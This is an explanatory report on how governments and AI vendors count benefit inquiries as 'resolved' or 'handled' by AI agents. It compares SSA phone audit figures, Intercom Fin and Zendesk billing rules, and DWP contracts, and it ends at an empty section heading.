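# What counts as resolution when AI agents handle citizens' benefit inquiries

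## What happens to a benefit inquiry after an AI agent answers it?

Agencies that provide pensions, disability benefits, unemployment support and help with medical costs receive very large numbers of inquiries about those payments. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) received about 94 million calls on its national line in the year to September 2025, according to *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit by the SSA Office of the Inspector General. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) serves around 20 million people, who contact it to start, check, change or query a claim, according to *Conversational AI Platform* (2025), its tender for new phone software.

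Software increasingly gives the first answer to a benefit inquiry. An AI agent is a program that converses with a citizen by voice or text and may also look up records or carry out a request. An inquiry is one citizen's need concerning a benefit, and it can take several contacts, each a single call, chat or visit. Agencies publish figures for the contacts that automation handled, such as the 40 percent of calls that SSA announced in *Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026). These figures don't measure whether callers got the right answer or the right money, which other people in other offices usually determine later.

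### The systems that answer

Much of the automation on benefit lines is simpler than the phrase "AI agent" suggests. A scripted menu plays recorded options and acts on a key press. Callers to Centrelink, the welfare payments arm of Services Australia, can use one to check payments, complete a rent assistance review or apply for an advance, according to the agency's *What the options are*.

A scripted chatbot accepts free text but can only return an answer that someone wrote beforehand. In *Digital Assistants*, Services Australia says its chatbots give "pre-approved responses" and reduce demand on staff. The Australian Public Service Commission reports in *Better customer experience through improved search, discover and help capabilities* that many customers' questions fall outside the script because there are too few accurate prepared answers. Services Australia has been trying out generative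 AI to add more.

Agents that run on large language models write a new reply each time. GOV.UK Chat, which the British government launched in its app in May 2026, uses the model behind Anthropic's Claude and answers only from official guidance. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) advises users to double-check its answers. The Government Digital Service reported in *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) that benefits were among the topics users asked about most in the first weeks. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reported that some US states were introducing chatbots for questions about Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

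DWP's phone system asks callers why they are calling and uses speech recognition to match their answer to one of a set of "intents", which the team worked out from 80,000 recorded utterances. It then directs the caller to a website or other self-service, or routes the call to staff. The system handles about a million calls a month, and the department stresses in *DWP: Conversational Platform* that it makes no decisions.

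SSA's phone bot also lets people speak freely, but the SSA Office of the Inspector General found that in fiscal year 2025 it drew on answers to 74 frequently asked questions. *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service*, from AARP, the US association for older people, describes the bot as generative AI. It may use generative AI to interpret speech, but with 74 set answers it has much the same limits as a scripted chatbot. GovCIO Media's *SSA Cuts Wait Times, Claims Backlog Through Tech Modernization* reports that by mid-2026 SSA's head of technology, Brian Peltier, considered generative and agentic AI ready for wider use at the agency.

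### Four kinds of inquiry

A new parent who asks what childcare support exists wants general information. An accurate answer that fits the parent's circumstances settles the inquiry, and someone who knows the rules could check the transcript the same day. The Government Digital Service measured accuracy, reliability, speed, safety and trust in its pilots of GOV.UK Chat (*5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026). These measures suit this sort of question, but none of them covers what users went on to receive. A parent who got a good answer and never applied is no better off, and the agency would find that out months later, if ever.

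Answers about the status of a claim are the easiest to verify, because anyone with access to the record could check them immediately. The caller wants to know how far a claim has progressed or when the next payment is due, and an accurate report of the record settles the question. Systems can still get these answers wrong. A Philadelphia legal aid lawyer told AARP about a client who asked whether SSA had processed a request to reconsider an overpayment, and the bot replied with information about railroad retirement and domestic partnerships.

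In a transaction, the citizen wants a record changed, such as an address, bank details or a statement of income. The request is settled when the record holds the new detail and the next payment reflects it, not when the agent replies "thank you, we have received your update". The earliest full check is therefore often the next payment day, though it can take longer. In *Centrelink appointment system a game-changer to slash wait times for age pension*, the Australian columnist Bruining describes a colleague who uploaded new figures for a parent's rental property, which should have raised the parent's age pension. Six weeks later the payment had not changed, and it took a phone call to fix it.

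Casework covers stopped payments, disputed decisions and anything else that needs an official to look at one person's file and decide. It is settled only when the official makes the right decision under the rules and the person receives any money that follows from it. The Social Security Administration (2026) reported in June that people disputing a disability decision were waiting an average of 266 days for a hearing in fiscal 2026. Nobody can know in the week of the phone call how such an inquiry will turn out.

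These kinds of inquiry overlap, which matters for software that sorts callers by their opening words. John McGing, a former SSA employee, called on behalf of his son to ask how to prevent overpayments that the government might later claw back. A useful answer depends on the son's own case, even though the question sounds like a request for general information. KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot* reports that the bot kept giving stock replies until it malfunctioned and transferred McGing to a person. A single percentage for calls "handled" combines questions that someone could check within the hour with questions that stay open for most of a year.

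### One stopped payment

Joan Pruitt, an invented caller aged 76, lives on her Social Security retirement benefit. Her bank changes its routing number, SSA flags her account for possible fraud, and her monthly payment stops. Something very similar happened in 2025 to a client of Christopher Hensley, a Houston financial adviser. Hensley told KFF Health News that the client had to borrow from her family and travel half an hour to an SSA office to prove her identity.

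The day after her payment fails to arrive, Mrs Pruitt calls the national line and tells the bot that it is missing. The bot gives her a general answer about direct deposit, refers her to the website and adds, "If you're finished, feel free to hang up," a line AARP heard when it tested the real bot. She hangs up, and the website then locks her out. AARP reports that the same thing happened to Dolores Taylor, an 84-year-old Alaskan whose payments had also stopped. Taylor says she asked for a callback that never came, and it took a US senator's office to fix the problem.

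Two days later Mrs Pruitt rings again and says "agent". The estimated wait is over five minutes, so the system offers her a callback, and she accepts. Her inquiry could easily end there unresolved. According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General, SSA cancels a callback if the system tries three times without an answer or if staff have not reached the caller by the end of the day, and it does not carry the callback over. Mrs Pruitt does get her call. An employee rings after nearly two hours, about the average for 2025, sees the fraud flag and books her an appointment at a field office.

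| Day | Event | Phone system | Benefit system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The payment does not arrive | Nothing | The stopped payment |
| 2 | First call: menu, bot's answer, hang-up | Times, recognised topic, how the call ended | Nothing |
| 4 | Second call: request for staff, callback, conversation | Time in queue, callback, length of call | The appointment and any note the employee writes |
| 12 | She proves her identity at the office | Nothing | The identity check |
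| 14 | A caseworker lifts the hold and approves the missed payment | Nothing | The decision |
| 17 | The money reaches her bank | Nothing | The payment that SSA sent |

The phone system's history of this inquiry stops on day 4. Its entry for day 2 is also misleading. SSA counts a call in the automated system as "abandoned" only if the caller disconnects before giving a response or completing a task. Mrs Pruitt stated her problem, got an answer and never went through to staff, so under SSA's definitions her first call would most likely count as handled by automation.

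The benefit system holds the part that matters to the caller, but it has no record of her first call. To link the two records, an agency needs an identifier that appears in both, so the caller has to prove who she is early in the conversation. Centrelink's "Smart IVR", for example, already authenticates callers, alerts them to outstanding tasks and lets them change a phone number during the call, according to Services Australia's *Personalised messaging and services on our phone lines*.

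Resolution is hard to measure mainly because the conversation ends before the outcome exists. When Mrs Pruitt hangs up on day 2, nobody has reviewed her account, so neither the transcript nor any database can show whether her inquiry ended well. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells contact-centre software with a "goal success rate". AWS's *AI agent metrics* explains that a language model reads the whole conversation and judges whether the AI agent met the customer's objective. A person or model reading the transcript can identify failures, such as a wrong answer or a caller who gives up in frustration, but even the best model can't confirm from the transcript that casework succeeded.

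The size of the gap depends on the inquiry. There is no gap when a caller updates a phone number and the record changes during the call. The gap may shrink for other inquiries too. The Social Security Administration said in June 2026 that it had put more than 340,000 Medicare claims through a process that automates every step from application to decision. Where software makes the decision as well as handling the conversation, there could be an outcome within minutes, although someone would still have to check that it was correct.

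### What each measure divides by what

Eight measures recur in discussions of automated service. The last column applies each to Mrs Pruitt's two phone calls and one inquiry.

| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | Mrs Pruitt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment rate | Contacts that begin with an automated system and end without reaching staff | All contacts that begin with an automated system | 1 of 2 calls |
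| Deflection rate | Contacts that the system moves away from staff | Contacts that would otherwise have gone to staff | 1 of 2 calls |
| Resolution rate | Conversations that meet the operator's rule for "resolved" | All conversations the AI agent takes part in | 1 of 2, if a hang-up counts as satisfaction |
| First contact resolution | Inquiries that one contact settles | All inquiries | 0 of 1 |
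| Repeat contact rate | Contacts that another on the same matter follows within a set number of days | All contacts | 1 of 2 calls, with a seven-day window |
| Abandonment rate | Contacts that the citizen ends before getting service | Contacts that join the queue for staff | 0 of 1 |
| Correct outcome rate | Inquiries that end with the benefit, decision or accurate information due under the rules, in time to use it | All inquiries | 1 of 1 if day 17 was soon enough, otherwise 0 of 1 |
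| Take-up | Entitled people who receive the benefit | All people entitled to it | 1 of 1 once payments resume |

Suppliers calculate resolution rates differently. Some count an inquiry as resolved when the person stops replying, while others require confirmation that the answer helped. Containment rates also depend on the method. AWS reports a "handoff rate", the share of contacts that the AI agent escalates to people, but the remaining share differs from the share who never reach staff if some callers give up in the queue. Suppose 100 calls begin with an AI agent, 40 go on to the queue for staff, and 10 of those callers give up waiting. Subtracting handoffs gives a containment rate of 60 percent. Counting everyone who never reached a member of staff gives 70 percent, which includes the 10 people who asked for help and didn't get it.

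An agency's abandonment rate depends on how it counts callbacks. Under the formula in AWS's *Metric definitions in Connect Customer*, a contact waiting for a callback does not count as abandoned. SSA counts callbacks that fail or that it cancels as abandoned, so its rate can't be compared with one calculated using the AWS formula.

The denominator of a deflection rate is partly a guess, because nobody observes how many callers would have gone to staff without the software. In *DWP: Conversational Platform*, DWP reports a 9 percent increase in deflection, which it calls the most effective way to cut costs, but doesn't give the starting level.

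First contact resolution is usually measured by survey, so the rate covers only the people who answered. SSA's figure for fiscal 2025 was 87 percent, but the SSA Office of the Inspector General notes that callers who dealt only with automation never got the survey. A repeat contact rate depends on how long repeat calls are counted. Social Security pays monthly, so a caller who trusts a wrong answer may not discover the mistake until the next payment day, well after a seven-day window has closed.

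Take-up is the hardest to obtain because its denominator includes people who never made contact and so don't appear in any phone system. Kern Family Health Care, a California health plan, comes closer than most operators to judging an AI agent by what happens afterwards. Its voice agent phones members whose Medicaid coverage is due for renewal and books appointments to complete the paperwork. Only county officials decide who is eligible. The plan cites a renewal rate of 94.9 percent in April 2026, according to KFF Health News' *AI Is Being Used to Boost Medicaid Enrollment, but Not Without Concerns*. This is a better measure than containment because it tracks coverage rather than conversations. But it covers only people who were already members, and it does not separate those who wrongly lost coverage from those who no longer qualified.

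## How does an AI agent's supplier decide that an inquiry was resolved?

The company that sells an AI agent often writes the rule for when a conversation counts as resolved. This section uses Intercom, whose AI agent is called Fin, and Zendesk as examples because both publish their rules in enough detail to follow a conversation from the first question to the invoice. Both sell to businesses that answer questions about things like refunds and subscriptions. A benefit agency may well use other software with a different rule.

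Intercom and Zendesk charge per resolution, so each used to apply the same rule to calculate its bills and its performance figure. In 2026 they separated the two. Intercom now bills for some conversations that its resolution rate excludes, while Zendesk's headline rate now includes conversations that it doesn't bill because they failed its own check.

### Fin: an answer, then silence

Fin must give an actual answer before an inquiry can count as resolved, Sher explains in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a guide for Intercom's customers. A greeting or a clarifying question isn't enough. For example, a man might ask a chat service running on Fin whether his help with rent will change if his adult daughter moves back in. If Fin asks how much she earns and he leaves without replying, Fin records no resolution.

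If the citizen types "ok thanks" after Fin answers, Fin records a confirmed resolution. If he asks a follow-up question or asks for a person, that counts as a request for further help, and the result depends on what happens next. If he types nothing for 24 hours, Fin records an assumed resolution, according to its pricing page. If he later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom deducts the resolution, even if the billing period has ended.

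Intercom charges the operator $0.99 for each confirmed or assumed resolution, and counts both as successes "regardless of whether [customers] explicitly confirmed it". But someone who stops replying may have their answer, may have gone to look for a tenancy agreement, or may have decided that the chat was useless. Sher confirms that Intercom bills for a frustrated customer who leaves after an answer, and suggests that operators set Fin to transfer people when it detects frustration. This only helps people who type something that shows their frustration.

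Asking for staff is supposed to prevent a charge, but Sher lists an exception that applies when an operator has set Fin to collect information before a transfer. If the person then goes silent without supplying it, Fin still marks the conversation as resolved and Intercom bills for it. On a benefit service, that could happen to someone who asks for a person, is asked for a claim number and doesn't have the letter with the number to hand.

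The rule for phone calls is looser. Intercom counts a voice outcome when a caller asks a question, receives at least one answer drawn from the operator's help material, and the call then ends. Mrs Pruitt's first call, which ended after one general answer, would count. The deduction applies to people who return to the same conversation, so it is unlikely to apply once a phone call has ended.

Until March 2026 Intercom billed only for resolutions. It now bills for "outcomes", which include some transfers to staff. An operator can write a procedure, a set of steps for Fin to follow, that ends by handing the person to a named team. If Fin completes the steps and makes the handoff, Intercom charges the same $0.99. If Fin transfers someone because it couldn't answer, or because the person asked for staff, Intercom doesn't charge. The citizen may not notice a difference between the two kinds of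 transfer.

Charging for a planned handoff is reasonable. An AI agent that collects the details of a change in income and passes them to a caseworker saves everyone some time, and an official has to finish that work anyway. Intercom also leaves these handoffs out of Fin's resolution rate. But if an agency published its number of billed outcomes as a measure of service, it would be counting people who were still waiting for a caseworker.

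### Zendesk: a second model reads the conversation

Zendesk's current rule dates from 18 May 2026 and covers messaging, email and voice. It first gives every conversation one of three statuses (Zendesk, 2026). An "unassisted" conversation contains only small talk or system messages. An "assisted escalation" goes to a member of staff, perhaps after the AI agent has checked the person's identity or collected some details. An "automated resolution" needs little more than for the system to recognise a request and respond to it.

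Zendesk then checks the automated resolutions. It waits 72 hours for the person to follow up. If they don't, a large language model reads the text of the conversation and judges whether the AI agent satisfactorily resolved the request. A conversation that passes is labelled a "verified resolution", and one that fails a "contained resolution".

Only verified resolutions use up the allowance that a customer pays for. In its publicity, Zendesk describes the verification as independent confirmation by a dedicated evaluation model and promises that customers pay only for outcomes that are "genuinely, confirmably resolved". The check improves on counting silence as resolution, because it can reject a conversation in which the AI agent answered the wrong question and the person gave up. However, the "independent" confirmation comes from a second model that reads the AI agent's conversation and is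 supplied by Zendesk, which also bills the customer.

By contrast, Zendesk broadened the automated resolution rate, the figure an operator is most likely to quote. Before 18 May, the rate was verified resolutions divided by all conversations, but the numerator now includes contained resolutions as well (Zendesk, 2026). A conversation that the checking model rejected therefore still counts towards the rate. Zendesk warned customers that their rate might rise because of the change.

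Zendesk also recalculated up to two years of past conversations under the new definitions. This keeps the dashboard consistent, but it may no longer match the rates an operator published before the change. Anyone comparing a rate published in April 2026 with one from July needs to know which formula produced each.

| What happens in the conversation | Fin: billed? | Fin: in resolution rate? | Zendesk: billed? | Zendesk: in headline rate? |
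|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person says the answer helped | Yes | Yes | If the checking model passes it | Yes |
| The person falls silent after an answer | Yes | Yes, after 24 hours | If the checking model passes it after 72 hours | Yes |
| The person asks for staff and reaches them | No | No | No | No |
| The operator's procedure ends in a planned transfer to staff | Yes | No | No | No |

Zendesk's wait is three times as long as Fin's, so more people who try the advice and find that it doesn't work should return before it ends. Neither wait lasts until the next monthly payment, but Fin's deduction has no time limit and could still apply if someone reopens the same chat five weeks later, after a payment doesn't arrive.

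### One thousand inquiries

The results these rules give can differ widely from what happened to citizens. In an invented example, a benefit agency receives 1,000 inquiries, each of which starts as one conversation with an AI agent. The agent passes 300 to staff, and the other 700 end without reaching a staff member. In 150 of those 700, the person says the answer helped. In the other 550, the person stops replying.

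Suppose that someone could follow all 700 afterwards:

| What happened to the person | Number |
|---|---|
| Got a correct outcome | 380 |
| Left with a wrong answer and believed it | 120 |
| Came back to the same conversation | 50 |
| Came back by another channel | 50 |
| Gave up | 100 |

The agency could truthfully publish any of these four figures:

| Measure | Inquiries counted | Share of 1,000 |
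|---|---|---|
| Containment at first contact | 700 | 70% |
| Confirmed or assumed resolution, after Fin's deduction | 700 − 50 = 650 | 65% |
| The same, after removing every repeat contact | 650 − 50 = 600 | 60% |
| Correct outcome through the AI agent | 380 | 38% |

The agency can read the first figure off the system's log. The second requires knowing who reopened a conversation, which Fin records. The third requires matching people across the phone line, email and chat, and the fourth requires the benefit records and someone who knows the rules. The gap between the top and bottom figures is 32 percentage points, and removing every repeat contact closes only 10 of them. The other 22 points are the 120 people who believed a wrong answer and the 100 who gave up. Counting repeat contacts would miss them because they never contacted the agency again.

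The size of the gap depends on the numbers chosen for the example, and it would be much smaller for a very accurate AI agent. The order of the measures is less arbitrary, because each successive measure excludes people who were wrongly included in the one before.

Counting only the people who confirmed would give a rate of 15 percent, well below the true 38 percent, because most people who get what they need don't say so. Some of the 150 who confirmed may also be among the 120 who got a wrong answer, since someone who is wrongly told that a payment is safe may believe it and type "thanks".

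At Intercom's price the agency would pay $643.50 for the 650 resolutions, which works out at $1.69 for each correct outcome.

Counting conversations rather than inquiries can raise the resolution rate when people have to ask twice. Suppose that the 50 people who changed channel had instead opened a new chat with the AI agent, received a second answer and stopped replying. There would now be 1,050 conversations and 700 resolutions, raising the rate to about 67 percent. Zendesk has counted usage per conversation and treated one person's visits over several channels as separate interactions, according to an older product listing, AppDirect's *Zendesk Automated Resolutions*.

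Zendesk's check improves the count, but it can still verify conversations in which the AI agent failed. Assume that the 50 people who reopen the same conversation do so within 72 hours and end up with staff, which leaves 650 conversations for the checking model. Assume also, generously, that the model identifies all 100 people who gave up and passes everyone else. It would verify 550 conversations, and Zendesk would bill for them. Yet 170 of those 550 people got no correct outcome from the AI agent: 120 believed a wrong answer and 50 went elsewhere. The headline rate would be 55 percent under the formula that Zendesk used before May. The current formula also counts the 100 people who gave up as contained resolutions, which raises the rate to 65 percent.

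There is little public evidence on how large these errors are. In a post on Intercom's user forum, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, evidueMaker (2026) asked whether anyone had matched email or phone records against Fin's resolutions. evidueMaker was considering building an auditing product, so they had an interest in finding a problem. Nobody replied with a measured rate of customers returning through other channels.

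One participant, whose company has about 2,000 conversations a month, had audited Fin's resolutions and typically found only a handful in which the customer was still struggling. The participant thought most of those customers hadn't followed Fin's directions or hadn't liked a correct answer.

That is some evidence that the rule can work well for a commercial help desk, but the rule transfers poorly to benefit inquiries. A reviewer who looks for visibly struggling customers will miss those who left satisfied with a wrong answer. A business can perhaps treat a customer who didn't follow the directions as "the cost of doing business", as this participant did, but a person who couldn't follow the directions for a benefit claim still doesn't have the benefit.

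### What the transcript leaves out

A model that reads only the conversation can still check many things, including whether the AI agent contradicted itself or misstated a published benefit rule that the model has learned. It doesn't get tired, and it can read every conversation, while a human reviewer would have to take a sample.

The second model can miss errors that depend on facts missing from the transcript. In the example of the man whose daughter is moving in, the right answer may depend on her earnings, her age and which benefit he receives. If he mentioned none of these, the AI agent may have answered a slightly different case without the transcript showing any error. The two models can also make the same mistake. If both rely on the same outdated help page, the second will approve the first model's wrong answer.

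The problem changes again when the AI agent also takes actions. A participant in the thread that evidueMaker started pointed out that a customer can leave happy after reading "your refund is on its way" even if the refund didn't go through. For every resolved conversation that triggered an action, the participant suggested checking the system that should have changed and flagging the cases where it hadn't. For a benefit agency, that would mean checking the bank details on the claim whenever the AI agent says "I've updated your bank details."

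| Question about the inquiry | What the transcript shows | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Did the reply address the question? | Usually enough to judge | Nothing, if the person described the need fully |
| Was general information correct? | The answer, and the facts the person mentioned | Current official guidance and the missing facts |
| Did a report of a claim's progress match the file? | What the AI agent told the person | The claim record at that moment |
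| Did a requested change take effect? | What the AI agent told the person | The benefit record, then the next payment |
| Did the person have to ask again? | Only messages in the same conversation | Contacts in every channel, matched by person |
| Did casework end in the right decision? | Nothing, if the decision came later | The decision, a check of it against the rules, and the payment |

Connecting the checking model to these records would remove several of the limits, but the check would then differ from the one Zendesk describes, which evaluates the text of the conversation.

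A transcript check can also miss inquiries that were resolved. Someone may ask a short question, get a correct answer and leave without replying, which gives the model little evidence that the inquiry was resolved. If the model rejects that conversation, Zendesk will label it contained even though the citizen got what they needed. A verified rate is therefore an estimate that can include unresolved inquiries and leave out resolved ones. To measure these errors, an agency would have to follow up a sample of conversations that the model passed and a sample that it failed.

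### What a government contract calls a resolution

Public buyers could write their own rule into a contract, and the Department for Work and Pensions has published definitions that could supply some of the wording. In an account of its phone system, the department defines deflection as re-routing a call to "an alternate channel of customer service", and self-service as answering the caller's query within the phone system, for example by stating the amount and date of the next payment. Self-service at least requires an answer, whereas a call can count as deflected as soon as the system sends the caller elsewhere.

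The department reports that the software successfully recognises speech 97 percent of the time and that routing callers to the right place first time has increased by 21 percent. Neither figure measures whether callers sent to a website found the answer there.

In its tender for a new system, worth an estimated £19.5 million before tax, the Department for Work and Pensions says the software should guide each citizen to "the most effective outcome". It lists "personalised call deflection and/or self-service offerings" among the possible outcomes, along with reaching the right member of staff first time. The performance levels the supplier must meet are in a draft contract, which the department shared with bidders through its procurement portal.

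Suppliers offer government buyers similar measures. One listing on the UK government's Digital Marketplace advertises an AI agent that can complete bookings and status checks, with dashboards that show containment, deflection, customer satisfaction, handling time and drop-off.

DWP's *Order Form* (2022), a published government contract for speech software from a company called Omilia, defines "Resolution" in terms of software faults, not callers' inquiries. Under its schedule on service levels, the supplier achieves a resolution when it acts to "fully repair the root cause of an Incident or to implement a workaround", where an incident is a fault or interruption in the software. The supplier has two hours to resolve the most severe incidents, and DWP can claim credits if it takes longer. The schedule's key performance indicators measure whether the supplier delivers its fault analyses and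 monthly reports on time.

The same schedule makes an exception for faults in recognising or interpreting speech. Because the software is "potentially idiosyncratic and non-deterministic", the supplier promises reasonable efforts to fix these faults, and a missed deadline doesn't count against it. These are the faults most likely to give a caller the wrong information. In its account of the system, DWP names misunderstood speech as a risk for that reason, and says it compares what callers said with what the system did and retunes the software.

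The contract is stricter about DWP's own requests for help. When the supplier delivers a fix, the clock stops while DWP checks whether it worked. DWP then either confirms that it did and can close the incident, or restarts the clock on the original incident. When DWP calls or emails the supplier's service desk, an automated response does not count as an answer.

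## What do public agencies count as an inquiry handled?

Agencies write their own counting rules. Separate teams of US government auditors have examined the rules for the Social Security Administration's national phone line and for an Internal Revenue Service (IRS) chat service for people who owe tax or haven't filed a return. The IRS staff used the same code to close a chat whether they had answered the question or sent the person to another department. The chat service doesn't pay benefits, but a benefit agency could easily do the same.

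### Where 93.5 million calls went

The Social Security audit grew out of a July 2025 meeting where Senator Elizabeth Warren doubted the wait times that Commissioner Frank Bisignano gave her and the two agreed to an independent review, according to the Social Security Administration's *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025).

The SSA Office of the Inspector General recalculated the monthly figures for fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025) from the phone system's data. The auditors concluded that SSA's published figures were accurate and that service improved during the year. Staff and automation together served 67.8 million callers, 65 percent more than in fiscal 2024.

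| What happened to the call | Calls in fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|
| Automation handled it | 34.7 million |
| Staff spoke to the caller after a callback | 23.8 million |
| Staff spoke to the caller after a wait on hold | 9.3 million |
| The caller hung up, or a callback failed | About 23 million |
| The caller got a busy message | About 3 million |

The auditors' counts of abandoned calls don't quite add up. The 23 million in the table covers people who gave up on hold or in the automated system. A separate count of 21.3 million covers only the queue for staff, including failed callbacks. Another 3.8 million people hung up inside the automated system between May and September 2025, but SSA has no accurate count for several earlier months. The last two figures total 25.1 million, more than the 23 million that should include both.

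"Accurate" here means that SSA calculated its figures correctly under its own definitions. The auditors didn't test whether callers got correct answers. *Fiscal Year 2026 4th Quarter Office of Audit Work Plan* (Anderson, 2026) scheduled a July 2026 audit of whether the automated system recognises callers' inquiries and responds to them accurately. The inspector general's office had included this audit in an earlier plan but had not started it.

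### What makes an automated call "handled"

SSA counts a call as handled by automation when the automated system serves the caller and doesn't route the call to staff. The count most likely includes calls like Mrs Pruitt's first, in which the caller states a problem, hears an unhelpful answer and hangs up.

Many handled calls are probably real successes. Callers can use the system to get proof of their benefits, order a replacement Medicare card, check on a claim or ask for a form. SSA counts both completed tasks and responses, but combines them in its published total. A separate count of completed tasks would show much more clearly how many callers got what they rang for.

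The Social Security Administration's (SSA) Office of the Inspector General found that, until April 2025, the agency reported its number of automated responses as its number of automated calls. A caller who asked about replacing a Social Security card and then about the location of a field office was therefore counted twice. SSA changed its method in April, and the auditors describe the figures as accurate from May onwards.

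They don't mention correcting the earlier months, so the annual total of 34.7 million probably includes some double counting. Later figures suggest the effect was large. In a 2026 letter to Senator Susan Collins, the Social Security Administration gave totals for October to April in three fiscal years. Subtracting the fiscal 2025 figures from the annual totals leaves the five months after the change.

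| Period | Calls received | Automation handled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 to April 2025 | 58.8 million | 24.7 million | 42% |
| May to September 2025 | 34.7 million | 10.0 million | 29% |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | 48.3 million | 13.2 million | 27% |

Automation's share of calls fell by almost a third once SSA counted each call only once, and it fell slightly further in the following period. The change in counting may not explain the whole drop. Calls surged in early 2025 because the new Social Security Fairness Act affected more than 3.2 million beneficiaries. Many of those callers may have had similar questions that a standard answer could cover, which may have raised automation's share during the surge.

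The counting error also makes the 65 percent growth figure less certain. Between October 2024 and April 2025, SSA served 19.1 million more callers than in the same months a year earlier, and automation accounted for 17.9 million of the increase.

The baseline for fiscal 2024 is uncertain too. The auditors put automated calls at about 300,000 a month, whereas SSA's letter lists 6.7 million for the first seven months, or about 960,000 a month. SSA used a different phone platform that year, and the auditors didn't check its data.

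### Callbacks that count as no wait

SSA's main measure of phone service is the "average speed of answer", the average time that callers wait on hold before speaking to an employee. In fiscal 2025 it was 15 minutes. If a caller accepts the first offer of a callback, SSA records a wait of zero, however long the callback takes to come.

Suppose ten people ask for staff. Three hold for 50 minutes each, and the other seven accept a callback that comes after 110 minutes. The average speed of answer is 15 minutes (150 minutes on hold divided by 10 people), but the ten people waited an average of 92 minutes to speak to someone.

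The real proportions were similar. About 72 percent of the calls that staff handled in fiscal 2025 were callbacks. Callers who stayed on hold waited 59 minutes on average, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report*. The SSA Office of the Inspector General put the average wait for a callback at 108.6 minutes. Weighted by the number of calls, the average wait between asking for an employee and speaking to one was about 95 minutes.

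SSA can reasonably separate time on hold from time spent waiting for a callback, because someone expecting a callback can do other things while someone on hold has to keep listening. But a callback that takes nearly two hours is still inconvenient, especially for a person who can't take calls at work. SSA doesn't estimate for callers how long the callback will take, and it didn't record the estimated hold times they heard before accepting one, so it can't work out how many people got their callback within the time they expected.

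The auditors seem to have planned to publish a combined figure. According to a March 2026 Washington Post report quoted by the news site Common Dreams, an unpublished draft of the audit included a "total wait time", which averaged between 46 minutes and more than two hours in 2025. The Post reported that this figure no longer appeared in the draft after SSA reviewed it. The published audit still gives the average callback and hold times, so readers can estimate the total, but few readers of a press release would do so.

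In June 2025 the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) reported that its staff had made 50 calls to the Social Security Administration (SSA) phone line, and more than half never reached a person. The average wait was 102 minutes. The sample was small, and the inspector general's average for people who waited on hold that month was lower, at 64.5 minutes. SSA's average speed of answer for June was 13.3 minutes.

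None of these SSA averages includes people who gave up or got a busy message. The inspector general's audit reports in its opening summary that about 25 million calls ended without service, although SSA's press release about the audit left this out. Altman (2026), who heads the advocacy group Social Security Works, nevertheless argues in *Trump is Illegally Undermining Oversight of His Social Security Sabotage* that the inspector general "buried" the finding.

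Under the definition that the auditors tested, SSA starts timing a call once the caller has chosen to speak to staff, so a quick answer from the chatbot doesn't enter the average. This weakens another objection, which Government Executive (2025) reported in August, from officials who feared SSA had begun to measure the time taken to reach the chatbot instead of an employee.

### Measures that came and went

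SSA changed the phone figures on its public performance page repeatedly during fiscal 2025. The SSA Office of the Inspector General lists these examples:

| Month | What SSA published |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Average speed of answer |
| November 2024 | The same, plus the percentage of callers who reached staff |
| March 2025 | Both of these, plus 13 measures for the year to date, including time on hold and the wait for a callback |
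| April 2025 | Average speed of answer, only three of the 13 (answer rate, busy rate and the length of calls with staff), six charts, three other totals for the year, and four live figures updated every two minutes |
| June 2025 | Nine charts, four live figures on waits and queues, and four measures for the year to date |
| July 2025 | Only average speed of answer, calls handled by automation, total customers served, and the percentage of calls answered within certain times |
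| August 2025 | Average speed of answer, calls handled by staff, and five charts comparing the year with earlier ones |

SSA staff told the auditors that these choices reflected what each new leadership team thought mattered most to the public. The agency had five commissioners or acting commissioners that year. In June 2025, Kornfield and Natanson (2025) reported in the Washington Post that SSA had taken down live phone data and stopped publishing benefit processing times.

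In July, SSA stopped publishing callback waits and the busy rate but kept publishing the number of calls that automation handled. Bisignano told lawmakers that SSA changed its published figures to avoid discouraging people from calling, according to Nextgov/FCW. A live display of a two-hour wait could well discourage someone who needs help with a claim, but that reasoning hardly applies to last month's average callback time, which mostly interests people who want to judge the agency.

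The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) asked SSA to publish fuller figures on how many calls the AI system receives, how many drop, how many go on to staff and how many callers give up because of the wait. These figures would show the public what happens to calls, but not whether the answers were right.

### Service did improve

The improvement the auditors found doesn't depend on counting callbacks as zero. People who waited on hold, people who took callbacks and people who gave up in the queue all did better by the end of the year.

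| Measure | October 2024 | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed of answer | 13 minutes | 30 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Average wait on hold, without a callback | 51 minutes | 100 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Average wait for a callback | 109 minutes | 152 minutes | 62 minutes |
| Calls abandoned in the queue | 1.6 million | 3.4 million | 0.9 million |

January was the worst month on all four measures, so comparisons that start there look especially good. But September was also much better than October.

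The SSA Office of the Inspector General attributed the gains to a new phone platform and changes in staffing. The old platform could take about 12,000 calls before callers got busy messages, while some queues on the new one could hold up to 40,000. From July, SSA also assigned about 1,000 field office employees a day to the national line.

Critics quoted by Government Executive credited only the extra staff, not the technology. The July figures partly support them, since the average speed of answer fell from 13.3 minutes to 7.5 in the month the field office employees arrived. But it had already fallen from about 30 minutes in January to under 12 in May, while the number of staff on the line shrank. Part of that earlier fall may reflect the end of the surge in calls.

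The reassigned employees couldn't serve field office visitors on days when they answered the national line. The auditors didn't measure the effect on those offices, but figures in the Social Security Administration's letter give some idea of it. Between October 2025 and April 2026, field office staff served 11.8 million callers, 23 percent fewer than in the same months a year earlier.

The same letter contains what may be the best evidence that SSA's phone service has improved. The national line received about 48 million calls between October 2025 and April 2026, almost exactly as many as it had two years earlier. Staff served 22.9 million of those callers, up from 16.3 million. Including calls to field offices, staff served 12 percent more people than two years earlier, even though SSA had fewer employees. The number of national calls that neither staff nor automation served fell from about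 25 million to 12 million.

### The figures for fiscal 2026

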